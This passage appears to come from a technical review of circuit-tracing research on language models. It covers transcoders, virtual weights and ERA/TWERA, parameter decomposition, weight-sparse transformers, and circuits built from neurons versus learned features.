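Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the method, with per-layer transcoders instead of a CLT, to look for planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Earlier researchers had often counted a model as planning if a probe could predict its later words from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could also predict the later output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which involves no planning.

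One test of whether a model plans ahead has two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must cause it to choose earlier words that fit. For example, a model that is going to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" should first say "an". Only the version with 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an" when it was needed, while the smallest versions always chose "a".

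In the graphs, features for "accountant" were already active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen ablated such features, the models became worse at choosing "an". When they multiplied the features' activations by five on prompts that a model had got wrong, the model often chose correctly, even at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help. The smaller models therefore seem to have part of the mechanism, but its effect is too weak.

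A simpler explanation for this result could be that the decoder vector of an "accountant" feature happens to promote "an" directly, without any intermediate features. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, so the intermediate features mattered. Designing this test probably required some idea of the path from one feature to the next.

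The Qwen models did less than Claude 3.5 Haiku when writing rhyming couplets. In the larger Qwen models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final word of the second. But the rest of the new line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line had, so these models met the first condition but not the second. In their graphs, features for the end of a line caused the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line only when the second was nearly finished. The method can therefore show that a model lacks a mechanism that researchers found in another model, at least as far as the transcoders capture it.

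Researchers no longer need access to a private model to trace a computation. The free tool *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) comes with ready-made transcoders for several open models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Building a graph for the largest Qwen model in the planning study took a minute or two.

*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to an image generator, and Yang, Xiong and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, 2026) used it to trace how a version of Gemma 3 answers questions about pictures. The features they found that combine what something looks like with what it means were all in the later layers. However, they ran all their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so their results are weaker evidence about the original model than the swap from Texas to California.

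## The case for circuits that hold across all prompts

An attribution graph explains what a model does on a single prompt, so a researcher who has traced the Dallas prompt has to trace a second prompt to learn about Oakland. A map of connections that stay the same on every prompt would describe the model's algorithm, much as source code describes what a program does with any input. It might also help researchers predict what the model would do on untried inputs.

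Transcoders seem to offer such a map with little extra work, because their weights are fixed once training ends. Ameisen and colleagues hoped to use the weights of their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to estimate a "connectome", neuroscientists' term for the wiring diagram of a nervous system. This connectome would describe the replacement model and might not describe the original.

### Virtual weights

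An edge in an attribution graph combines the effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ through the residual stream with its effect through attention heads. Only the residual stream path has the same strength on every prompt.

With per-layer transcoders, that strength is the dot product of the decoder vector of $s$ and the encoder vector $e_t$ of $t$. A CLT feature has several decoder vectors, because it writes to every layer from its own, $\ell_s$, to the one just before $t$ reads the stream at layer $\ell_t$, so they have to be added up first. If $d_s^{\to\ell}$ is the vector for layer $\ell$ and $f_s$ is the activation of $s$, then, leaving aside the model's rescaling of the stream, $s$ contributes $f_s V_{s\to t}$ to the input of $t$, where

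$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\to \ell}\Big) \cdot e_t .$$

This number is the virtual weight from $s$ to $t$. No single number can describe the routes through attention, because their strength changes with the attention pattern.

### Interference

Nearly every pair of features has a virtual weight, even if the model never uses the connection. Suppose a million features write in random directions to a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B. The cosine similarity between one of these directions and a later feature's encoder vector would typically be about 0.02 in size. But with a million features, about 120 similarities would exceed 0.08 by chance, and the largest would be around 0.1. A researcher could not distinguish a real connection of similar strength from these chance similarities using the weights alone.

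Such connections can be harmless. If a feature for tax forms and a feature for naming games are never active together, the weight between them has no effect, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues call such weights interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

They tried to remove the interference by taking account of which features are active together. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average contribution that $s$ makes to $t$ over a dataset, counting only tokens on which $t$ is active:

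$$\mathrm{ERA}_{s\to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_s\,\mathbf{1}(f_t>0)\big]\;V_{s\to t}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(f_t>0)$ is 1 when $t$ is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so a second version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens on which $t$ is strongly active:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{s\to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\;V_{s\to t}.$$

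In an invented example with 1,000 tokens, the target feature, which promotes the names of games, has an activation of 4 on five tokens, 1 on another five and 0 on the rest. Its average activation is therefore 0.025.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax forms | 0.9 | Never with the target | 0 | 0 |
| Capital letters | 0.3 | At strength 2, where the target is at 1 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
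| Board games | 0.1 | At strength 6, where the target is at 4 | 0.003 | 0.48 |

The largest virtual weight vanishes under both corrections. ERA gives the other two sources about the same score, while TWERA scores the board games feature much higher, even though it has the smallest virtual weight.

When the team ranked connections by TWERA for the real feature for naming games, many more of the top connections made sense. The most sensible ones from the original list, including one with a feature for ultimate frisbee, remained.

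But the weight of 0.1 from board games could itself be an accident, and TWERA would still put it first because the two features are so active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights have high TWERA values, so the correction does much more than remove large accidental weights. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out that this makes the results sensitive to the choice of dataset.

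Discarding connections as interference can lead to wrong predictions about a model's behaviour on new inputs. A connection counts as interference only because its two features were never active together in the texts examined. An unusual prompt, such as a jailbreak, might activate both, and the discarded weight would then have an effect.

### Ten thousand sums

Another way to reduce interference is to study only features that are active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept the features active on at least 10 of the prompts and examined the virtual weights between these features.

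Arithmetic suits this method because researchers can plot a feature's activation on a 100-by-100 grid, with a square for each addition problem. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one for a first number ending in 6 appears as ten evenly spaced stripes. The grid fully describes the feature on these prompts, so researchers don't have to guess its meaning from sample texts.

Most of the connections made sense, and the circuit for 36 + 59 turned out to be one case of a more general scheme. Features for the individual numbers fed into "lookup table" features, like the one for 6 + 9, and these fed into features for the sum or its last digit. For example, a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 received input from the lookup features for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

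Without the lookup features as an intermediate step, a feature for "the sum is 5" would also be active on a wrong sum. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. If the "sum is 5" feature took its input directly from features for the two numbers, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to exceed the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 consist of the same four contributions in different pairs, so at least one of them would exceed the threshold too, and the feature would be active on a sum of 4 or 6.

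Almost none of the features represented the full answer until the last layers. As seen through the CLT, the model combines many rough rules to reach it. The team also published an interactive map of the virtual weights between 2,931 features that are prominent when their smaller, 18-layer model adds numbers.

### Why most connections remained obscure

Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues had a few more successes. For instance, they saw that features for particular kinds of harm fed into features for harmful requests in general. But they mostly found connections between features "rather difficult to understand" without reference to a prompt.

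Attention is another cause besides interference, because virtual weights leave out everything that attention heads carry between features. One could calculate a separate set of weights for each head, but these would be of little use unless one also knew when the head attends to what, and they would still miss effects that pass through several heads in turn.

Filtering by co-activation also hides inhibition, and hides it most thoroughly when the inhibition is most effective. Suppose the weight from tax forms in the example were −0.9, and the tax feature really did prevent the model from naming games. The two features would never be active together, so their ERA and TWERA would be zero, just as if the connection were an accident.

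### What the weights reveal without a dataset

Co-activation is not the only way to identify accidental connections, because one can calculate how many to expect by chance. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, did this for the model's own neurons and attention heads, without training a transcoder. If the matrix $W$ describes what one part writes to the residual stream and $R$ describes what another part reads, the strength of their connection is

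$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, $C$ is just the absolute cosine similarity between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. If the directions were random in a stream of $d$ dimensions, the average of $C^2$ would be exactly $1/d$.

GPT-2 small has about 620 million pairs of neurons in which one could write to the other. About 14 of these pairs would have a similarity of at least 0.2 by chance, but Wang found 140,927. Pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5 also had more strongly correlated activations on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The weights therefore contain a lot of real structure that a researcher can find without running the model.

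Wang also sorted GPT-2's 144 attention heads into communities based on the connections between them. One community of 30 heads contained all five "induction heads", which help the model copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When Wang froze the outputs of the whole community at their averages, the model lost 94.7% of its ability to predict the second half of a random sequence that repeats itself. Freezing comparable sets of randomly chosen heads removed a median of 1.9%. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so other heads in the community also contribute to copying.

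This is good evidence that the communities are meaningful, although Wang tested only this one, because its function was already known. The method also takes only 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. It doesn't describe the information that passes along each connection.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues used fixed weights to describe individual transcoder features. Their method, WeightLens, first compares a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token and keeps the tokens that match unusually well. It then finds earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to the feature (more than three standard deviations from the average) and adds the tokens from their descriptions. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token and discards those that don't activate the feature. WeightLens requires neither a dataset nor a language model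 to write the explanations.

WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The team used a judge model to compare these descriptions with those from older methods, which are based on the texts that activate a feature. The judge was at least as good at writing texts that activate a feature when it used the WeightLens descriptions. But features were more often active only on texts that matched their descriptions when the descriptions came from the older methods, probably because many features also depend on context, which WeightLens ignores.

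The features that WeightLens can describe respond to particular words and were already the easiest to interpret. In Gemma and Llama, they were least common in the middle layers. When WeightLens failed to describe a feature, the methods based on activating texts usually did poorly too. Describing simple features from the weights therefore takes less compute and is more independent, but this approach is little help with difficult features.

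### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition also avoids transcoders, by dividing the original model's weights into simpler parts. A model probably doesn't need all its weights on every input. If researchers could find parts that are each needed on only some inputs, those parts might correspond to the separate mechanisms the model has learned.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which defines a model's mechanisms as the set of components that, on average, allows the shortest description of the model's behaviour on each input. Each component took up as much memory as the whole model, which made the method impractical beyond toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more practical by splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces and ablating them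 by random amounts, but it still used toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied this version to GPT-2 small, but used only two sentences, about the sports Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play.

The first decomposition of a language model on general text came from the company Goodfire. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split every weight matrix in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, except those that convert tokens to vectors and back. They write each matrix as

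$$W = \sum_c p_c\, q_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

For an input $x$, component $c$ measures how far $x$ points along $q_c$ and adds that multiple of $p_c$ to the output. The remainder, $\Delta$, is whatever the components leave out. A second network estimates how important each component is on the current token, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. During training, the researchers run the model with altered weights,

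$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, p_c\, q_c^{\top} + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1 .$$

A component with an importance of 1 has to stay as it is, while one with an importance of 0 may be present, absent or anywhere in between. The training loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{few}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{rare}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

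The first two measure how much the model's predictions change under the altered weights. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$ the values of $m$ are random, and for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}$ an optimiser searches for the values that change the predictions most. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{few}}$ penalises high importance, so that the model needs few components for each token. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rare}}$ adds a penalty for components that are important on many tokens, which discourages the method from combining unrelated jobs in one component. $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ keeps the remainder small.

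Many combinations of components need to be tested because removing all the seemingly unimportant ones at once can hide effects that cancel out. If one component raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it.

The stricter test also rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. A decomposition could have a separate component for every training text, each reproducing the right output on that text alone, and reveal nothing about the model. It would pass if researchers always removed all the other components together. It should fail when the components for other texts are left in, because they would interfere.

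The method could build a general account from explanations of single prompts. Suppose one prompt needs the components in set A and another needs those in set B. If unimportant components are harmless in any combination, a model with only A and B should handle both prompts correctly. Researchers could keep combining explanations until they covered a task, then a wider range of text, and eventually perhaps the whole model. There is no comparable guarantee that two attribution graphs can be combined.

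The decomposition produced about 10,000 components that were ever important, and an average token used 205 of them. The original model's loss was 2.71 nats per token. With only the important components running, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached 8–12% of the way through its training. Using OpenAI's SAE at a single layer of GPT-4 degraded that model by a similar amount, but the two models differ so much in size that the comparison is loose.

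The method has its clearest advantage in the attention layers, where it found components that span several heads, including a pair that detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". When the researchers replaced all four MLPs, the model also lost less performance with this method than with transcoders that had a similar number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on matching objectives.

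The main weakness is that removing the wrong combination of supposedly unimportant components can destroy the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, which is already substantial. The divergence was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is needed before explanations can be combined. They think perfect robustness would be too much to ask, because a thorough search can exploit tiny effects in parts of the model that hardly matter. In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team added that the search had been important for finding the components an output really needs, which they think casts doubt on circuits from other methods.

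Even a robust set of components would not be an algorithm without the functions that relate them. Bushnaq and colleagues connected their components in attribution graphs, which show only how strongly one component influenced another on a given prompt. Nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph without running the model.

The team did edit the model by hand, changing what one component for emoticons writes so that the model would complete a colon with "o". The edit worked, but a conventional method that trained a small set of extra weights on 947 examples had fewer side effects. The team had also chosen the task because it seemed to involve few components.

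### Larger models and looser requirements

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied Goodfire's method to single matrices from larger models. A judge model was given four texts on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With Goodfire's components, the judge was right 20% of the time for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen3-8B. With components from the paper's own method, it was right 62% and 57% of the time.

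Their method trains the components together with something like an SAE. It pairs each component with a feature in the model's activations, and the component is on only when that feature is active. Training compares the components' output directly with that of the original matrix, so it doesn't have to rely on changes in the model's final predictions many layers later.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, into 442,368 components. They looked for a well-known circuit that completes sentences such as "After Ann and Bob met, Bob gave the book to". To predict "Ann", the model has to detect that "Bob" appears twice. The decomposition contained components for repeated names and for the later steps of the circuit. Deleting one pair of components from the weights largely removed the attention pattern that helps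 the model avoid the repeated name.

GPT-2 small is the largest language model that anyone has split throughout its layers. For models with billions of parameters, the results cover one matrix at a time. In the larger-scale work, Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that unimportant ones be harmless in any combination, after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. Without these requirements, there is much less reason to expect explanations of different prompts to fit together. Under their looser definition, even an ordinary transcoder counts as a parameter decomposition.

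Cao and colleagues score the link between two components by multiplying how active they are together by how well the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. This score has the same form as ERA, so, like ERA, it depends on the dataset and can miss a component that keeps another switched off.

### Training models to have small circuits

If a model's weights are too tangled to map, researchers can instead train one with simpler weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with models that write Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which leaves far fewer accidental connections.

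The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else in the model frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model running severely damaged performance on its task.

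The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. (The nodes include attention channels and the points at which the parts read from or write to the residual stream, as well as neurons.)

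A more complicated circuit predicts whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a list inside another list has two opening brackets and an average of 0.2, while a simple list has an average of 0.1, so the circuit gets both right.

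This mechanism implies two mistakes. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the model should mistake it for a simple list. If a code comment before a simple list contains an extra opening bracket, the average rises to 0.2 and the model should close the list twice. Gao and colleagues tested the complete model, and it made both mistakes. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

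That result comes closer to the original ambition than anything in the CLT work, because the researchers used their understanding of the mechanism to predict failures on new inputs. But they found the circuit by starting from a particular task. Reading a circuit directly from the weights would require following every connection of its parts, including those that matter only for other tasks. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them, so Gao and colleagues think they could have understood the circuit without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples of the task.

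*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models have individual explanations, far more than in ordinary models.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of similar ability. If the total number of parameters is fixed, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model.

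They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two to perform matching computations, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar change involving colons in Python code had a weaker effect. These early results show that some signals correspond, but not that the two models use them in the same circuit.

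Limiting the number of active neurons takes less compute than limiting the number of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones contribute on any token. The model matches the loss of an ordinary model that has an eighth as many neurons per layer. Using descriptions of sampled neurons, GPT-4o-mini distinguished passages that activated a neuron from those that didn't 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the ordinary model.

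The main example is the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model completes with "eat". A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of the probability of "eat", and ablating those neurons reduced that probability to 20% of its original value. For 14 of 15 other prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons also kept at least 95%, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. These sizes aren't directly comparable to the 12 nodes of the quotation-mark circuit, because they count only MLP neurons and attention is left running. Each of these circuits also explains just one prompt, while the quotation-mark circuit works for a whole task. Sparse activations make it easier to see which neurons produced an answer, but the fixed connections between those neurons can still be dense.

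## Whether a circuit needs learned features or can be built from neurons

Most researchers who trace circuits in existing models build them from learned features, and two comparisons from 2025 seemed to justify this. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Samuel Marks and colleagues found that circuits of SAE features did better than circuits of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons.

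Arora and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They found that circuits of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE features. They think neurons had done badly because researchers measured the wrong part of the MLP and used a poor method to choose which units to keep. If they are right, researchers can trace a circuit without training a second network, and the circuit will have no error nodes.

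### Activations and outputs

Earlier comparisons of circuits often used "neurons" to mean the entries of an MLP block's output vector. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of these entries per layer, one for each dimension of the residual stream. Neurons in the usual sense are the block's 14,336 hidden units, whose contributions add up to that vector.

If a single neuron is responsible for a behaviour, a circuit of neurons needs only one node to capture it. A circuit of output entries could need thousands, because the neuron adds a multiple of its output vector $w$, which may have sizeable entries in thousands of dimensions. The output vector also has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect a behaviour to depend on only a few of its entries.

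Arora and colleagues compared circuits built from neurons with circuits built from learned features on Marks and colleagues' benchmark, which tests whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. The benchmark has four kinds of unfinished sentence and pairs each sentence with a version that needs the other form of the verb.

| Task | Original | Changed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple subject | The parents (are) | The parent (is) |
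| Verb inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers (like) | The athlete that the manager (likes) |
| Verb after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like (does) | The athletes that the managers like (do) |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars (have) | The secretary near the cars (has) |

For each task, the team used 300 pairs to estimate how much each unit affects the choice of verb. They built circuits of different sizes from the highest-scoring units and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs, with ablated units set to their average values. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of output entries, and the factor was about the same in Gemma 2 2B. Switching from output entries to neurons alone removed much, but not all, of the gap with SAE features.

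### Estimating each neuron's effect

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so ablating them one at a time would be slow. Researchers instead use gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the output score $s$, which is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. The gradient measures how much $s$ would change if the neuron's activation $v$ changed slightly.

Arora and colleagues first used a standard method, integrated gradients. If $v(x)$ is the activation on the original sentence and $v(x')$ the activation on the changed version, the neuron's attribution is

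$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = \big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v\,=\,v(x')+\alpha\,(v(x)-v(x'))} d\alpha .$$

This is the difference between the two activations, multiplied by the average gradient between them. Suppose the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(v-1)$ and the activation rises from 0 to 3, so the score rises from 0 to 2. The gradient at the end is 1, and multiplying it by 3 would overestimate the effect. The average gradient is 2/3, and multiplying that by 3 gives the correct value of 2. Researchers have to approximate the average by sampling. Ten evenly spaced samples, the number the team used, would give 2.1 in this example. Each sample needs its own backward pass through the model, and earlier research found the results noisy in deep models.

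The team then switched to relevance patching, or RelP, which they and another group, Jafari and colleagues, developed at about the same time. It needs only one backward pass, because it takes the gradient in a simplified version of the model:

$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial s_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial v}\bigg|_{x} .$$

The simplified version freezes part of each nonlinear operation at the value it had on the prompt.

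| Operation | Formula | Frozen part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalization | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | The denominator |
| SiLU | $t\,\sigma(t)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ | $\sigma(t)$ |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$ | The attention pattern $A_{qk}$ |

RelP freezes attention and normalization in the same way as attribution graphs built with transcoders. It also freezes part of the SiLU, which lets it trace effects through the original MLP. The freezing changes only the gradients, and the team tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

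RelP needs one more correction because a gated neuron multiplies two sums together. If a neuron has a gate sum of 3, an up sum of 2 and an activation of about 5.7, multiplying each sum by its gradient gives both of them credit for the full 5.7, or 11.4 in total. RelP therefore halves the gradients at the multiplication. Without this "half rule", the attribution would double at every MLP, so an effect that passed through ten of them would look 1,024 times too large.

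The gradient measures how much a neuron contributes when the gates in later layers are frozen as far open as they were on that prompt. It therefore misses any effect that changing the neuron might have had by opening or closing one of those gates.

### A circuit of 200 neurons

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons (fewer than one in 2,000 in the model) had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This closed the remaining gap with SAEs trained on the MLP's output. The completeness result suggests that the circuit isn't missing a redundant second group of neurons.

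Matched pairs of sentences are easy to write for grammar, but much harder to write when nobody knows what the model is responding to. The team therefore repeated the test using only the original sentences, with zero in place of $v(x')$. Neurons still gave much smaller circuits than most of the alternatives, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients.

The connections between the neurons are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues used RelP to estimate each neuron's direct effect on later ones, then kept only the strongest connections. They needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read in a diagram, even though a person could read descriptions of 200 neurons. They compared only ways of scoring connections between neurons, so the test doesn't show whether SAE features would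 have needed fewer connections.

It can also be hard to tell what the neurons in a circuit do. Arora and colleagues used descriptions from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, in which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to describe every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One neuron in the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" is positive on plural nouns in several languages. Another is negative on plural subjects such as "they". Both are obviously relevant, but Arora and colleagues discovered this by reading the texts that activate them. The automatic description of the first neuron mentions words for "qualities or categories", and the description of the second mentions "direct references to objects or concepts". A reader could not learn from either description that the neuron helps the model choose between "has" and "have".

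### Dallas and addition with neurons

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept the neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every task and at many token positions.

This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The team picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the feature groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The groups were neurons for Dallas, for Texas, for states and for capitals, neurons that promote the names of capitals, and neurons that promote "Austin".

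The team then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except the one for states. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

Finding the same six groups in a different model, using different units, is striking, but the team knew which groups to look for and chose 23 of 257 neurons partly because their descriptions fitted. The steering results are better evidence, because steering a group would not change the answer in the expected way if its neurons' descriptions were misleading. Suppressing a group is still a less demanding test than Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California.

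Changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 was, surprisingly, enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions. The neuron's negative pole is active on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. This result is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts are usually spread over many neurons, if this neuron helps with the general step from a state to its capital rather than storing any particular capital.

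For addition, the team searched more systematically. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and tested how well each neuron's attribution distinguished sums with a particular last digit from the rest. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score of 0 or 1 is perfect. For every last digit, they found at least one neuron that scored above 0.9 or below 0.1.

Among so many neurons, a few might have scored well by chance. To check this, the team also looked for neurons that track the remainder when the sum is divided by other numbers. For divisors such as 3 and 7, which have no special role in decimal arithmetic, every score was between 0.4 and 0.6, so the last-digit neurons are unlikely to have scored well by chance.

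The automatic descriptions would not have led anyone to these addition neurons. The description of a neuron for sums ending in 7, for example, is about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents. It may accurately describe when the neuron fires in ordinary text, but it does not indicate that the neuron takes part in addition.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Arora and colleagues' result does not directly contradict Ameisen and colleagues', because the two teams ran different tests.

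| | Ameisen and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | An 18-layer model of their own | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Learned units | Transcoders, including CLTs | SAEs |
| How they chose neurons | By activation | By estimated effect on the output |
| Measures | Included reconstruction error and how easy units were to interpret | Faithfulness and completeness on verb agreement |

Choosing neurons by activation puts them at a disadvantage, because later layers may ignore the output of a very active neuron, and the answer may be determined by a weakly active one. Arora and colleagues criticise Ameisen and colleagues for not running the obvious comparison, which would have kept the gradient-based tracing method and replaced only the CLT features with neurons.

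But Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, whose features are poorly suited to tracing because the original MLPs still lie between them. Their result therefore does not show that neurons match CLTs. Their SAEs were also ready-made, with eight features for every dimension of the residual stream, and better ones might have given smaller circuits. Adding features alone may not make much difference, though, since in Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with about 65,000 features gave circuits roughly the same size as SAEs with 16,000.

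The team let a circuit include the SAE's error term as a node if the term's attribution was high enough, which favoured the SAEs. That node can carry a whole vector of unexplained information, so a circuit that uses it may look smaller than it is.

Counting nodes also ignores how easy each one is to understand, which is a larger problem. If 200 features have clear meanings and 200 neurons do not, the circuit of features is a better explanation than an equally faithful circuit of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues measured interpretability and found an advantage for transcoders. Arora and colleagues give examples of meaningful neurons, but no comparable interpretability score for the neurons and SAE features in their circuits.

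Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, still take the older view that circuits of neurons are dense and hard to read. They support this view by citing earlier work on polysemantic neurons, and give it as their reason for developing a method for SAE features. They also count the outputs of attention and MLP blocks as neurons, the choice that Arora and colleagues blame for the poor results.

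Yin and colleagues also describe the large number of features as a practical difficulty. Two layers with 32,768 SAE features each have more than a billion possible connections, compared with about 206 million between the neurons of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B. To avoid testing connections one by one, their method records the features' activations and uses a sparse regression to predict later features from earlier ones. This takes much less computation, but a connection found this way shows only that one feature helps predict another, not that changing the first would change the second.

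In a fairer comparison, researchers would choose neurons and CLT features by the same attribution method, in the same model and on the same prompts. They would then measure how many of each a circuit needs, how much of the behaviour each leaves unexplained, and how well people understand them without being told which are which.

### Finding groups of neurons without choosing a task

People chose verb agreement, state capitals and addition as tasks in advance, but a model's own computations may not divide up the same way. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Goodfire, therefore started from ordinary text and looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. They cite Cammarata's essay as a reason for studying neurons and their circuits directly.

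They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, mostly taken from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. On each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron at the final token affected the model's most likely next token, $\hat y$:

$$a = \left|\, h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h} \right| ,$$

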